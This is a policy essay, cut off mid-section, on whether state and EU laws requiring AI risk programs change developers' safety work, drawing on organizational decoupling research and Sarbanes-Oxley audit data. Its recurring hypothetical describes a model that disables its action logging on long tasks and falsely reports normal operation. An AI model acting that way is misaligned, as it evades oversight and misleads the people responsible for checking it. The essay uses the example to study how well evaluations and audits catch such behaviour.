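# Would mandated AI risk programs change safety work inside AI developers, or only the paperwork?

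## What AI developers must do, and what decoupling would mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For years they managed the dangers of their models under policies they wrote themselves and could drop at will. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require a risk program, or soon will. The developer must assess what its models could do, reduce the dangers it finds, write down the results and report some of them to a government office.

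A mandated AI risk program can make models safer only by changing safety work, which is the work staff do to train a model to behave well, test it, monitor it in use, build safeguards around it and decide whether to release it. Researchers who study organizations have found some mandated programs that changed daily work and others that existed mainly for outsiders to look at. They use "decoupling" to mean a lasting gap between a formal program and the actual work, or its results.

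Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the first of the month. Two weeks earlier, a test that its risk program requires shows that on long programming tasks the model sometimes switches off the software that logs its actions, then reports that everything went normally. In one company, this result goes to the people who decide on releases. They hold the model back, the training team changes its methods and retrains it, and the testers repeat the test before anyone sets a new date. Another company records the same result deep in a long document, notes that the rate fell below its threshold, and releases the model on the first. Both companies ran the test and can publish truthful reports, and a reader of those reports might struggle to tell the companies apart.

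### Four laws and who checks compliance

California, New York and Illinois each have the developer write its own safety framework, a published document that describes which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act requires an identical framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The topics in Illinois's SB 315 are nearly the same, according to the firm's later note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU AI Act imposes broader duties and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice, under which the developer again writes its own framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think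 tank CSIS, covers both the Act and the code. The laws differ more in who checks that developers comply.

| Law | Duties begin | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The Attorney General, by suing; no routine inspection | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
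| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, largest models | August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 set the pattern for the other states. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those duties concern catastrophic risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,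 or evading its developer's control.

The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the developer then takes, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of models it runs only internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no threshold and names no test. An earlier draft, preserved among the bill's versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), called for a protocol describing "in specific detail" how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, and for yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the resulting approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to secure safety.

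Since the developer writes its own framework, whether a release breaks the law depends on what the developer has promised. If the framework commits the company to hold back any model that switches off its logging, releasing one breaks the framework, and the Attorney General can sue. If the framework requires only that senior staff consider such results, the company complies by considering them. The company may also amend the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties start. Still, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that ignores its published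 framework and claims to follow it is breaking the law.

Someone would still have to discover that a developer wasn't following its framework, and the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York has a settled way to check. California's officials work mostly from what developers send them. With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, as long as it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

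New York will have a dedicated supervisor. The governor signed the final text on March 27, 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so that office could add requirements without returning to the legislature. The office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 10 it opened registration for large developers, who must sign up by January 1 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. On November 17 the state's Attorney General, who shares enforcement with the office, announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General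 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

Illinois went furthest on verification. Its bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit report covers material deviations from the developer's framework, as well as its internal controls and governance. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The arrangement resembles the outside audits of US public companies' financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its main limit is that the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework,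 so a company could pass even if the tests in its framework miss the danger.

The EU's rules cover more models, because the threshold for the strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the AI Office can designate smaller models too. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act accepts evaluation by the developer's own staff, but the code of practice asks signatories for outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find qualified experts. CSIS describes a heated dispute over the code's request for outside evaluation. Industry argued that it went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Commission can fine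 developers under Article 101. Under Article 93 it can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that the state laws do not provide.

### Permission that a regulator can refuse

None of the four laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The New York and Illinois laws resemble an approval requirement, because a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. But the Illinois statement, which is filed with a fee, lists business names, office addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about whether a model is safe. Under a license, the developer would need permission to train or release a model, and the regulator could refuse.

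In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced ones. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how licenses could apply to the data center, the training of a model and its deployment. Under this plan, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing hardware, might need a license for the data center, and OpenAI might need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The regulator could grant the deployment license only if the developer showed that the model behaves safely and fixed any problems found in testing. Under that condition, the second company in the disabled-logging example could not have released its model on the first of the month.

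Smith also recognized that the science of testing AI models was in its infancy, and that the people who understood it worked mostly in industry and universities. A regulator without that expertise can still refuse permission, but it may do so for the wrong reasons, or grant permission because the paperwork looks good. Congress passed no licensing law. California's legislature passed a stricter bill of another kind, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

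On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for something like licensing in the form of a voluntary framework. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that developers would then offer the models first to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, classified benchmarks of cyberattack and defense abilities determine which models are covered. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory license.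 Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could hardly have created one without citing an existing statute or going to Congress for a new one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI received approval for a broad release in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes these events and adds that officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by the same author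 (Adam Conner, 2026), also calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The label came from more than one side of politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had used much the same words in June. Kristian Stout, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), viewed the order more favorably. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he praised it for not demanding a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that the review could still become a form of gatekeeping. The government delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by request, which matters more here than the label. Such a request can change a release date without the developer's own risk program having any influence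 on it, so a delay alone is poor evidence that the program works.

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations, not yet law, that would leave fewer decisions to developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline standards itself, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law merely by following standards it wrote. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Two laws already signed would support these changes. SB 813 provides for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

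### The program and the work

A risk program consists largely of procedures and documents: a safety framework with thresholds, an assessment of each new model against them, reports that accompany releases, incident notices, summaries for state offices and a channel for employees to raise concerns. Companies divide these tasks differently, but policy, legal and compliance staff usually draft the framework and the filings. Evaluators supply the test results, sometimes with outside groups, and a committee or senior executive signs off.

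Safety work is mostly engineering and research. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, researchers give it alignment training, which aims to make it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend within the limits set for it. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Another team watches for misuse and odd behavior once people are using the model. Executives decide on the release, usually under pressure from a launch date and from competitors.

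Testing is on both lists. The same evaluators often measure dangerous abilities for the framework and look for flaws that the training team can fix, so if a legal requirement changed the engineers' work, it would most likely do so through them. They would also be the first to lose time to paperwork if the number of required documents grew.

### Four links and three outcomes

A finding from the risk program can affect safety work through four links:

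1. **Training.** The finding leads staff to change the data, the feedback or the methods with which they train a model. A second test on the retrained model would show whether the change helped.
2. **Release.** Executives delay, restrict or cancel a release because of the finding, or add safeguards before they go ahead.
3. **Staff and compute.** Managers assign people, or time on the company's AI chips, to the problem. Compute is scarce in these companies, and a safety project competes for it with the next model.
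4. **Upward reporting.** Employees tell senior people about problems that they would otherwise have kept within the team. A program can also work in reverse here, if staff learn to soften a result that would trigger paperwork or a delay.

The state laws cover these links unevenly. SB 53 comes nearest to the release decision, since a developer's framework must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of that decision. The most detailed rules are about upward reporting. Under SB 53, a large developer must run an anonymous channel for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and must give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. Illinois has similar rules. New York's legislators removed whistleblower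 protections from RAISE before it became law, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. SB 53 covers training only indirectly, as one of many measures a developer might choose to reduce a risk. No provision sets how many people or how much compute a developer must devote to safety.

A mandated program could have any of three results. It may change safety work, as in the company that held its model back and retrained it. It may exist alongside that work without improving it, either because staff do not carry it out in practice or because they carry it out faithfully but it does little for safety. Organizational researchers treat these two cases as separate types of decoupling. Or it may take staff time and compute away from safety work. An evaluator who spends a month formatting results for four jurisdictions cannot use that month to look for a failure nobody has yet thought to test for, and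 compute used to repeat a required test is not available for research. These results can occur together in one company, where a program occasionally stops a bad release but also slows the research that would have made the model better behaved.

Telling these results apart requires cases in which a test found a problem and someone can trace what the company did next. Counting tests or delays is not enough. A test that finds nothing gives no one a reason to change anything, so a smooth release afterward is consistent with all three results. Even when a test does find a problem, the law may not be the reason for the company's response. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that holds back a flawed model in 2027 might have done the same in 2025 without a statute.

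## Why organizations separate formal programs from daily work

In the 1970s most theorists held that companies, schools and hospitals set up departments, rules and procedures to coordinate their work. Researchers who went inside organizations often found that these structures did little coordinating. Staff broke rules and did not carry out decisions, and evaluations were too vague to guide anyone. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why organizations would keep adding such structures. Much of the later research on decoupling starts from their answer.

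### Structures that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions, universities and public opinion give organizations ready-made ideas of what a responsible organization has, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety program. They called these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they improve the work, not because the ideas are necessarily false. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy, so lenders, officials and its own staff are more willing to trust it. One that leaves them out risks being accused of negligence. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, it hires economists whose analyses nobody may read or believe, and when a plan fails, managers cite the analyses to show that they acted prudently.

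A frontier developer's risk assessment could serve the same purpose. After an accident, a company with extensive documentation of the model's risks would be easier to defend than one with none, even if nobody who approved the release had read it.

Organizations run into trouble when the structure they are expected to have conflicts with their technical work. General rules fit particular cases badly. A conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient, and a bus company must run its required routes even when few people ride. Rules from different authorities can also contradict each other. In an AI company, a filing deadline stays the same even if the evaluators have just found something odd and want another week.

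Meyer and Rowan considered what managers could do when outside rules conflict with daily work. They could refuse the rules and lose the support that comes with them. They could follow every rule rigidly and cut the organization off from people it has to deal with. They could admit that the structure doesn't fit the work, or promise to reform it, but either would discredit the structure they have. The stable solution is to keep the program and the work apart. Managers leave the work to professionals. They define goals by activity, so that a hospital sets out to treat patients, which is easier to show than curing them. They avoid collecting data on results and let staff settle practical problems informally. They also keep inspection minimal and largely ceremonial, because close inspection would expose the gap between the program and the work.

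Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies usually accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because trusting an organization gives them a steadier relationship with it than inspecting it would. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that officials often promote a practice in public while silently expecting organizations not to take it very seriously.

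Decoupling need not involve fraud. Staff who believe in their organization often work hard outside its formal programs to make things run, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. A frontier AI developer could do excellent safety work while its legally required program is only a ceremony. The law would then have changed nothing, even though the developer's researchers had made its models safer.

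If outside expectations shape formal structure, companies that face the same expectations should develop similar structures. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 article by DiMaggio and Powell reprinted in 2000, describes three pressures that produce this similarity. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others with power over the organization. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy peers who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals, who learn similar ideas of good practice and bring them to their employers. Frontier developers face all three. The state laws require nearly the same framework. Nobody knows how to measure the chance of a rare catastrophe, so a company writing its first framework has good reason to borrow from an established one. Safety researchers who change jobs take their methods with them.

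Similar formal programs don't reliably indicate similar daily work. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviewed four decades of research and found that scholars still had not agreed on what is supposed to become similar across organizations, or how to measure it. In one study it describes, public organizations in the UK complied heavily with outside pressure but converged much less on common practices.

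### Programs that nobody carries out, and programs that don't work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on policy-practice decoupling, in which a program exists on paper but staff do not carry it out, and had overlooked means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the program faithfully but it does little for its goal. Bromley and Powell considered means-ends decoupling more common and consequential. Boxenbaum and Jonsson illustrate it with a university that runs a system for monitoring the quality of its teaching and research exactly as designed, while knowing that the system measures quality poorly.

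Suppose the developer whose model sometimes switches off its logging has promised in its framework to test every model in its final form. The final version arrives late, so the evaluators test an earlier one and someone copies the result into the report. The committee that should review the result meets after the launch. This is policy-practice decoupling, and an inspector who compared the test records with the release date would catch it.

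Now suppose that the evaluators test the final version carefully, the committee waits for the result, and the model passes. Every task in the test takes less than an hour, but this model switches off its logging only on tasks that run for a day. The company has kept all its promises without reducing the danger, which is called means-ends decoupling. An inspector who checked only whether staff had followed the framework would find no violations.

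As governments, funders and customers demand more accountability, Bromley and Powell expect the problem to shift from organizations skipping tests to organizations running useless ones. Outsiders can check whether staff followed a procedure, so organizations face pressure to follow it. It is harder to establish whether the procedure works when the link between activity and result is unclear. Organizations respond by monitoring and evaluating even more. Their internal structures grow more complex, they keep reforming, and they often divert resources from their core goal.

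*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) draws on a search of two decades of articles and describes a similar sequence, in which closer monitoring pushes organizations from symbolic adoption into real effort that may still fail. Its examples include a research consortium that missed its goal despite ample resources and a part-time work policy in the British police that barely increased part-time work. Such cases show that organizations can carry out a program faithfully and still miss its goal, but they are weaker evidence that this has become the most common kind of failure. Frontier AI developers may also differ from a police force in important ways.

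Fixing one form of decoupling can even worsen the other. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes this problem in sustainability standards, the voluntary labels on products such as coffee and timber. Wijen calls a field opaque when causes are hard to separate, practices vary widely and outsiders cannot see what companies do. Standard setters who want real compliance in such a field write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and teach everyone the same best practices. These measures make cheating harder, but they also stop people from adapting to local conditions. For example, a flat ban on child labor gives auditors a clear rule to check, but small farmers told critics of the Fairtrade label that enforcing it could reduce families' incomes and therefore their children's chances of going to school.

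AI development is opaque in all three respects. If a law fixed the list of tasks for the logging test, inspectors could compare companies, and no evaluator could quietly drop the hard tasks. But the list would become a poor test as soon as developers built models that worked for days at a time. Wijen believes that rule makers can reduce this trade-off, though not remove it, by considering how the parts of a problem interact, allowing variants for particular settings, and encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own. Wijen's argument is conceptual and uses the labels only as illustrations, so how severe the trade-off is for AI is still unknown.

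### Companies' own practices as the legal standard

An inspector also needs a standard to apply, and the regulated companies may end up supplying it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea from US employment discrimination law, which is broad and ambiguous enough that managers largely decide what it means in daily practice. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, a 1999 article by Edelman and coauthors, uses internal grievance procedures as an example. Personnel and legal professionals promoted the procedures as a way to comply, and companies adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance. Courts then adjusted their ideas of fairness to include them. The procedures now brought a legal benefit, which gave other companies a sound reason to copy them. The law is "endogenous" in that part of its content comes from the organizations it regulates.

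*When Organizations Rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and antiharassment policies first became symbols of compliance inside organizations and later influenced how judges understood compliance. Such policies may do little to advance the law's purpose. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book, contrasts the near-universal spread of antidiscrimination policies with the continued underrepresentation of women and minorities, especially in high-level positions. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, who saw the same pattern in financial regulation, drew three contributing factors from Edelman's book: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for companies.

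AI laws that let developers write their own frameworks meet all three conditions. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk. The catastrophes the law is meant to prevent are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a framework works. Law firms, auditors and consultants will advise several developers at once. The process Edelman described, in which companies' own practices become legal standards, has already happened once with AI. Developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then required every large developer to have one. Meyer and Rowan noticed the same tendency among carmakers, which tried to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car.

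Companies' own numerical limits may become the accepted standard. Suppose most frameworks accept a model that disables its logging in fewer than one task in a thousand. An Illinois auditor would have no other figure to use, because the audit measures each company against its own framework. New York's new office, if it writes rules, would have those same frameworks to consult. After a few years, a company that meets the figure would look prudent, even though nobody had shown that one in a thousand is safe.

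Edelman's evidence applies only partly here, because it comes largely from court rulings on discrimination. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its framework, so judges may rarely have occasion to approve one. Auditors and state offices would matter more. It is reasonable for officials to borrow from companies where companies know the most about testing, but it does harm when officials treat a common practice as adequate without asking whether it catches dangerous models. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards itself, which could prevent this if officials look beyond the existing frameworks when writing those standards.

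People may change their work to fit what an auditor can check. *Decoupling Revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Power described audits spreading through organizations while remaining only loosely related to the organizations' core goals, and he saw new or enlarged units for managing audits as one apparent sign of decoupling. In time employees absorb the values of auditing. They supply the information auditors want even when this adds nothing to performance or harms it, and they reshape their activities to make them auditable.

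An AI evaluator who runs a fixed test of 500 tasks gets a score that an auditor can verify and compare with last year's. A colleague who spends three weeks watching a model for behavior that nobody has yet described may have nothing to file. If managers reward work that leaves a record, the company could run more tests every year and learn less about its models, even if everyone acts honestly.

### Conditions that favor or discourage decoupling

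*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms facing identical pressures decoupled formal programs from daily work in different ways and for different reasons, and some did so unintentionally. Decoupling is therefore not an inevitable result of regulation. Some of the conditions that theorists have linked to it suggest it is more likely at frontier developers, while others suggest it is less likely.

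Vague goals favor it. Developers can word their own frameworks loosely, and alignment has no single agreed measurement.

Organizations are also more likely to separate formal programs from daily work when outsiders cannot observe that work. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect individually, with high school graduates, whom nobody can so easily discredit. A released chatbot is more like a car, since many people use it and can publicize its failures. Outsiders have more difficulty judging training methods, models that a company runs only internally, and failures too rare for ordinary users to encounter. State legislators wrote their laws mainly for these hidden risks, which are also where developers can most easily keep formal programs separate from daily work.

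Cost also matters. Writing a report takes staff time, while delaying a model can mean losing revenue and a lead over competitors, and the state fines are too small to change that comparison much. A developer that considered only cost would carry out the reporting duties and resist any finding that would delay a launch.

According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, organizations are more likely to separate a practice from daily work when they doubt that it works, and late adopters who gave in to outside pressure were less likely than early adopters to implement it. Developers that wrote frameworks before any law required them resemble the early adopters, at least if they wrote them out of concern about risk and not to forestall regulation. A company that writes its first framework to satisfy the Attorney General has less reason to believe in it.

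Committed professionals are the strongest reason to expect more than paperwork. The research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review found that decoupling, the separation of formal programs from daily work, was least likely where powerful people inside the company cared about implementation. Some employers created equal opportunity positions only for show, but the people they hired tried to do the job, and their offices eventually changed how the employers behaved. AI safety staff often chose the field because they worry about the technology, and a legal duty could give them an argument they lacked before. But their influence depends on who holds power, since decoupling was more common where top executives could dominate their boards. Handing the work to professionals is also one way managers avoid looking at it closely. Dedicated researchers might do good work that executives ignore and that never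 becomes part of the program.

The last condition is credible inspection. A mandate can both encourage and discourage decoupling. Studies in the same review associate decoupling with strong coercion, especially by an authority the organization distrusts. They also find that companies are reluctant to decouple when they have close ties to the government and expect it to monitor them. A law that coerces companies without inspecting them therefore adds pressure to decouple without the monitoring that discourages it. California's law comes close to this because it provides for no routine inspection. New York's supervisory office and the Illinois audits should discourage empty programs more. But unless inspectors may question the tests themselves, neither will do much about a test that staff run faithfully but that misses the danger.

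### Could more regulation reduce control?

So far the worst outcome has been a program that makes no difference, apart from the resources it consumes. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes something worse: as AI grows more complex and regulation expands, companies could add more formal governance and lose actual control of their systems. Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, describes four mechanisms:

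- Responsibility spreads across legal, compliance, ethics, security and audit teams until no one clearly has the authority to decide.
- Companies build visible bodies with little power, such as an ethics committee that cannot veto a deployment.
- Control passes to outside vendors while the company stays legally accountable.
- Layers of approval slow the response when something goes wrong.

Frimpong distinguishes this from Power's later work on risk management, which dealt with procedures that multiply categories of risk without reducing the underlying uncertainty. Frimpong focuses instead on who ends up with the authority to act.

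The paper is conceptual. It offers six propositions for other researchers to test and does not claim that inversion happens everywhere. It mainly discusses banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies that depend on AI systems built by others, so the third mechanism hardly applies to a developer that trains its own models, but the other three could. For example, a company with separate reviewers for California, New York, Illinois and the EU might take longer to withdraw a dangerous model than one where a single executive can order it.

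Frimpong's concern about delay applies in an emergency, but before a release, delay is often the purpose of oversight. A developer that takes two extra weeks to approve a model because evaluators found a problem has gained control over it. Legal duties also don't always divide authority among more people. SB 53 makes developers share employees' disclosures with officers and directors, which could bring bad news to people with the power to act on it. Frimpong recommends giving oversight staff a clear veto and access to technical information, and a law could require both. The hypothesis is best read as a warning about programs in which many people review a model but nobody can stop its release.

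### Predictions

These arguments lead to expectations that evidence from other industries, and from AI developers themselves, can support or contradict.

1. Frameworks will become similar faster than the safety work behind them does. Large differences in practice between companies with nearly identical documents would bear this out.
2. A mandate will change the cheap things first, such as reports, job titles and complaint channels. If developers regularly gave up revenue or compute because of a required test, the cost argument would look too pessimistic.
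3. Inspection will raise compliance more than it reduces harm. In other industries, inspected programs should then show fuller records but smaller gains in injuries, pollution or fraud. Should harm fall as much as compliance rises, means-ends decoupling would be less of a worry than Bromley and Powell suggest.
4. Where committed staff have real power, a program that began as ceremony will come to govern daily work. Researchers call this recoupling, and András Tilcsik's case study of a government agency is one place to look for it. Programs that stayed ceremonial for decades despite such staff would count against it.
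5. Auditors and regulators will adopt developers' own thresholds. A regulator that imposed a test the developers had resisted, and kept it, would be evidence against Edelman's account in this field.
6. If Frimpong is right, companies with more overlapping reviews will respond to incidents more slowly. Faster fixes after a new law would contradict the hypothesis.
7. Companies that assess themselves will report few serious problems until some outside event exposes them, since managers who want to preserve confidence have little reason to look hard. US public companies have reported on their own financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for about two decades, so researchers can compare what those reports disclosed with the errors that came to light later.

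## Sarbanes-Oxley: how often control reports revealed real weaknesses

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. The act requires public companies to examine their internal controls, the procedures that should prevent or catch errors and fraud. A simple control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also enter it in the accounts. Like the AI laws, SOX leaves much of the examining to the company.

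### Who reports and who checks

Section 302, which took effect in August 2002, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports. It also requires management to establish and maintain controls and regularly evaluate whether they work (Ge and McVay 2005). Section 404(a) requires management to state in each annual report whether the controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Management cannot call them effective if they contain a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go uncaught.

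Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and publish a separate opinion on them, a process called auditor attestation. The opinion is adverse if it reports a material weakness and clean if it does not. Larger public companies have needed this opinion since November 2004. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, later exempted many small, newly listed and low-revenue companies, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

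The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms, every year for those with more than 100 public clients and every three years for smaller ones. Inspectors choose some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence.

On paper, SOX is stricter than even Illinois's AI law. SOX auditors all work to the PCAOB's standards rather than each company's own framework, use a common definition of a material weakness, and know that an inspector may later review their files. If SOX reports often miss real problems, there is little reason to expect a looser program to do better.

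### Checking reports against later corrections

A company that reports no material weakness may have good controls, may have failed to look for problems, or may have found one and kept quiet. Researchers can rule out the first explanation when the company later issues a restatement, a correction of accounts it had already published. Suppose a company states in March 2007 that its controls are effective, then admits in 2008 that it had recorded some sales a year too early. Its controls had let a significant error through, so the 2007 report was wrong.

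GAO lists such a restatement among the indicators of weak controls. DeFond and Lennox (2015) go further in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, reasoning that a material misstatement can occur only where a material weakness exists. AI developers issue nothing equivalent to a restatement, so outsiders lack this routine way to check their reports.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to control weaknesses. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so an accurate report would have disclosed one. Only 32.4 percent disclosed one during the period when their accounts were wrong. The rest told investors their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time. SEC officials had already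 noticed that companies were reporting fewer weaknesses each year, and this result suggested that the decline might not mean better controls.

Incentives as well as honest mistakes seem to explain why some companies did not disclose weaknesses. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Disclosure was more likely if a company had poor finances or earlier reporting problems, if its auditors had put in more effort, or if its auditor or management had recently changed. New auditors and managers may have less to lose by exposing a predecessor's mistakes.

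Other samples give different rates, most of them no higher. Rice and Weber counted only first-time restatements in which the company acknowledged a control weakness. DeFond and Lennox dropped both conditions and found much lower rates. The four largest audit firms had issued adverse opinions to 19.9 percent of their clients with misstated accounts in 2005, and to only 3.8 percent in 2010. A 2023 study that GAO summarizes found a rate of 34 percent among 53 restating companies, although it also counted warnings from the year before the misstatement.

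### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 companies have a material weakness. I chose that figure for easy arithmetic, and it is not an estimate. Suppose also that companies with a weakness disclose it at Rice and Weber's rate of 32.4 percent, and that no company without a weakness reports one by mistake.

| | Reports a weakness | Reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a weakness | 32.4 | 67.6 | 100 |
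| Has no weakness | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 32.4 | 967.6 | 1,000 |

An investor who picks a company at random faces a 10 percent chance that it has a weakness. Of the 967.6 companies with clean reports, 67.6 have a weakness, or about 7 percent. A clean report therefore lowers the investor's estimate by three percentage points. If the program caught every weakness, a clean report would lower the estimate to zero. At the rate that DeFond and Lennox found for Big Four clients in 2010, a clean opinion would lower the estimate only to 9.7 percent.

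The disclosure rate comes only from companies that restated their accounts, and the rate among all companies with weaknesses could be higher. A company that reports a weakness and fixes it may never misstate its accounts, so it would never enter the sample. If 60 percent of all companies with weaknesses disclosed them, a clean report would lower the chance of a weakness to about 4 percent. Nobody knows the real rate, because researchers can't count weaknesses that stay hidden and cause no restatement.

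The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's statement that its tests found no serious problem. How much such a statement should reassure a regulator depends on how often the tests would catch a real problem and how often the company would then disclose it.

### Penalties for the companies that warned

Certifying faulty controls as effective breaks a legal requirement, so a company that does it might expect worse treatment than one that reported honestly. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what happened to both kinds of company after a restatement. Of the 659 companies in the sample, which restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, 134 had reported a material weakness in advance and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged when they restated that their controls had been weak.

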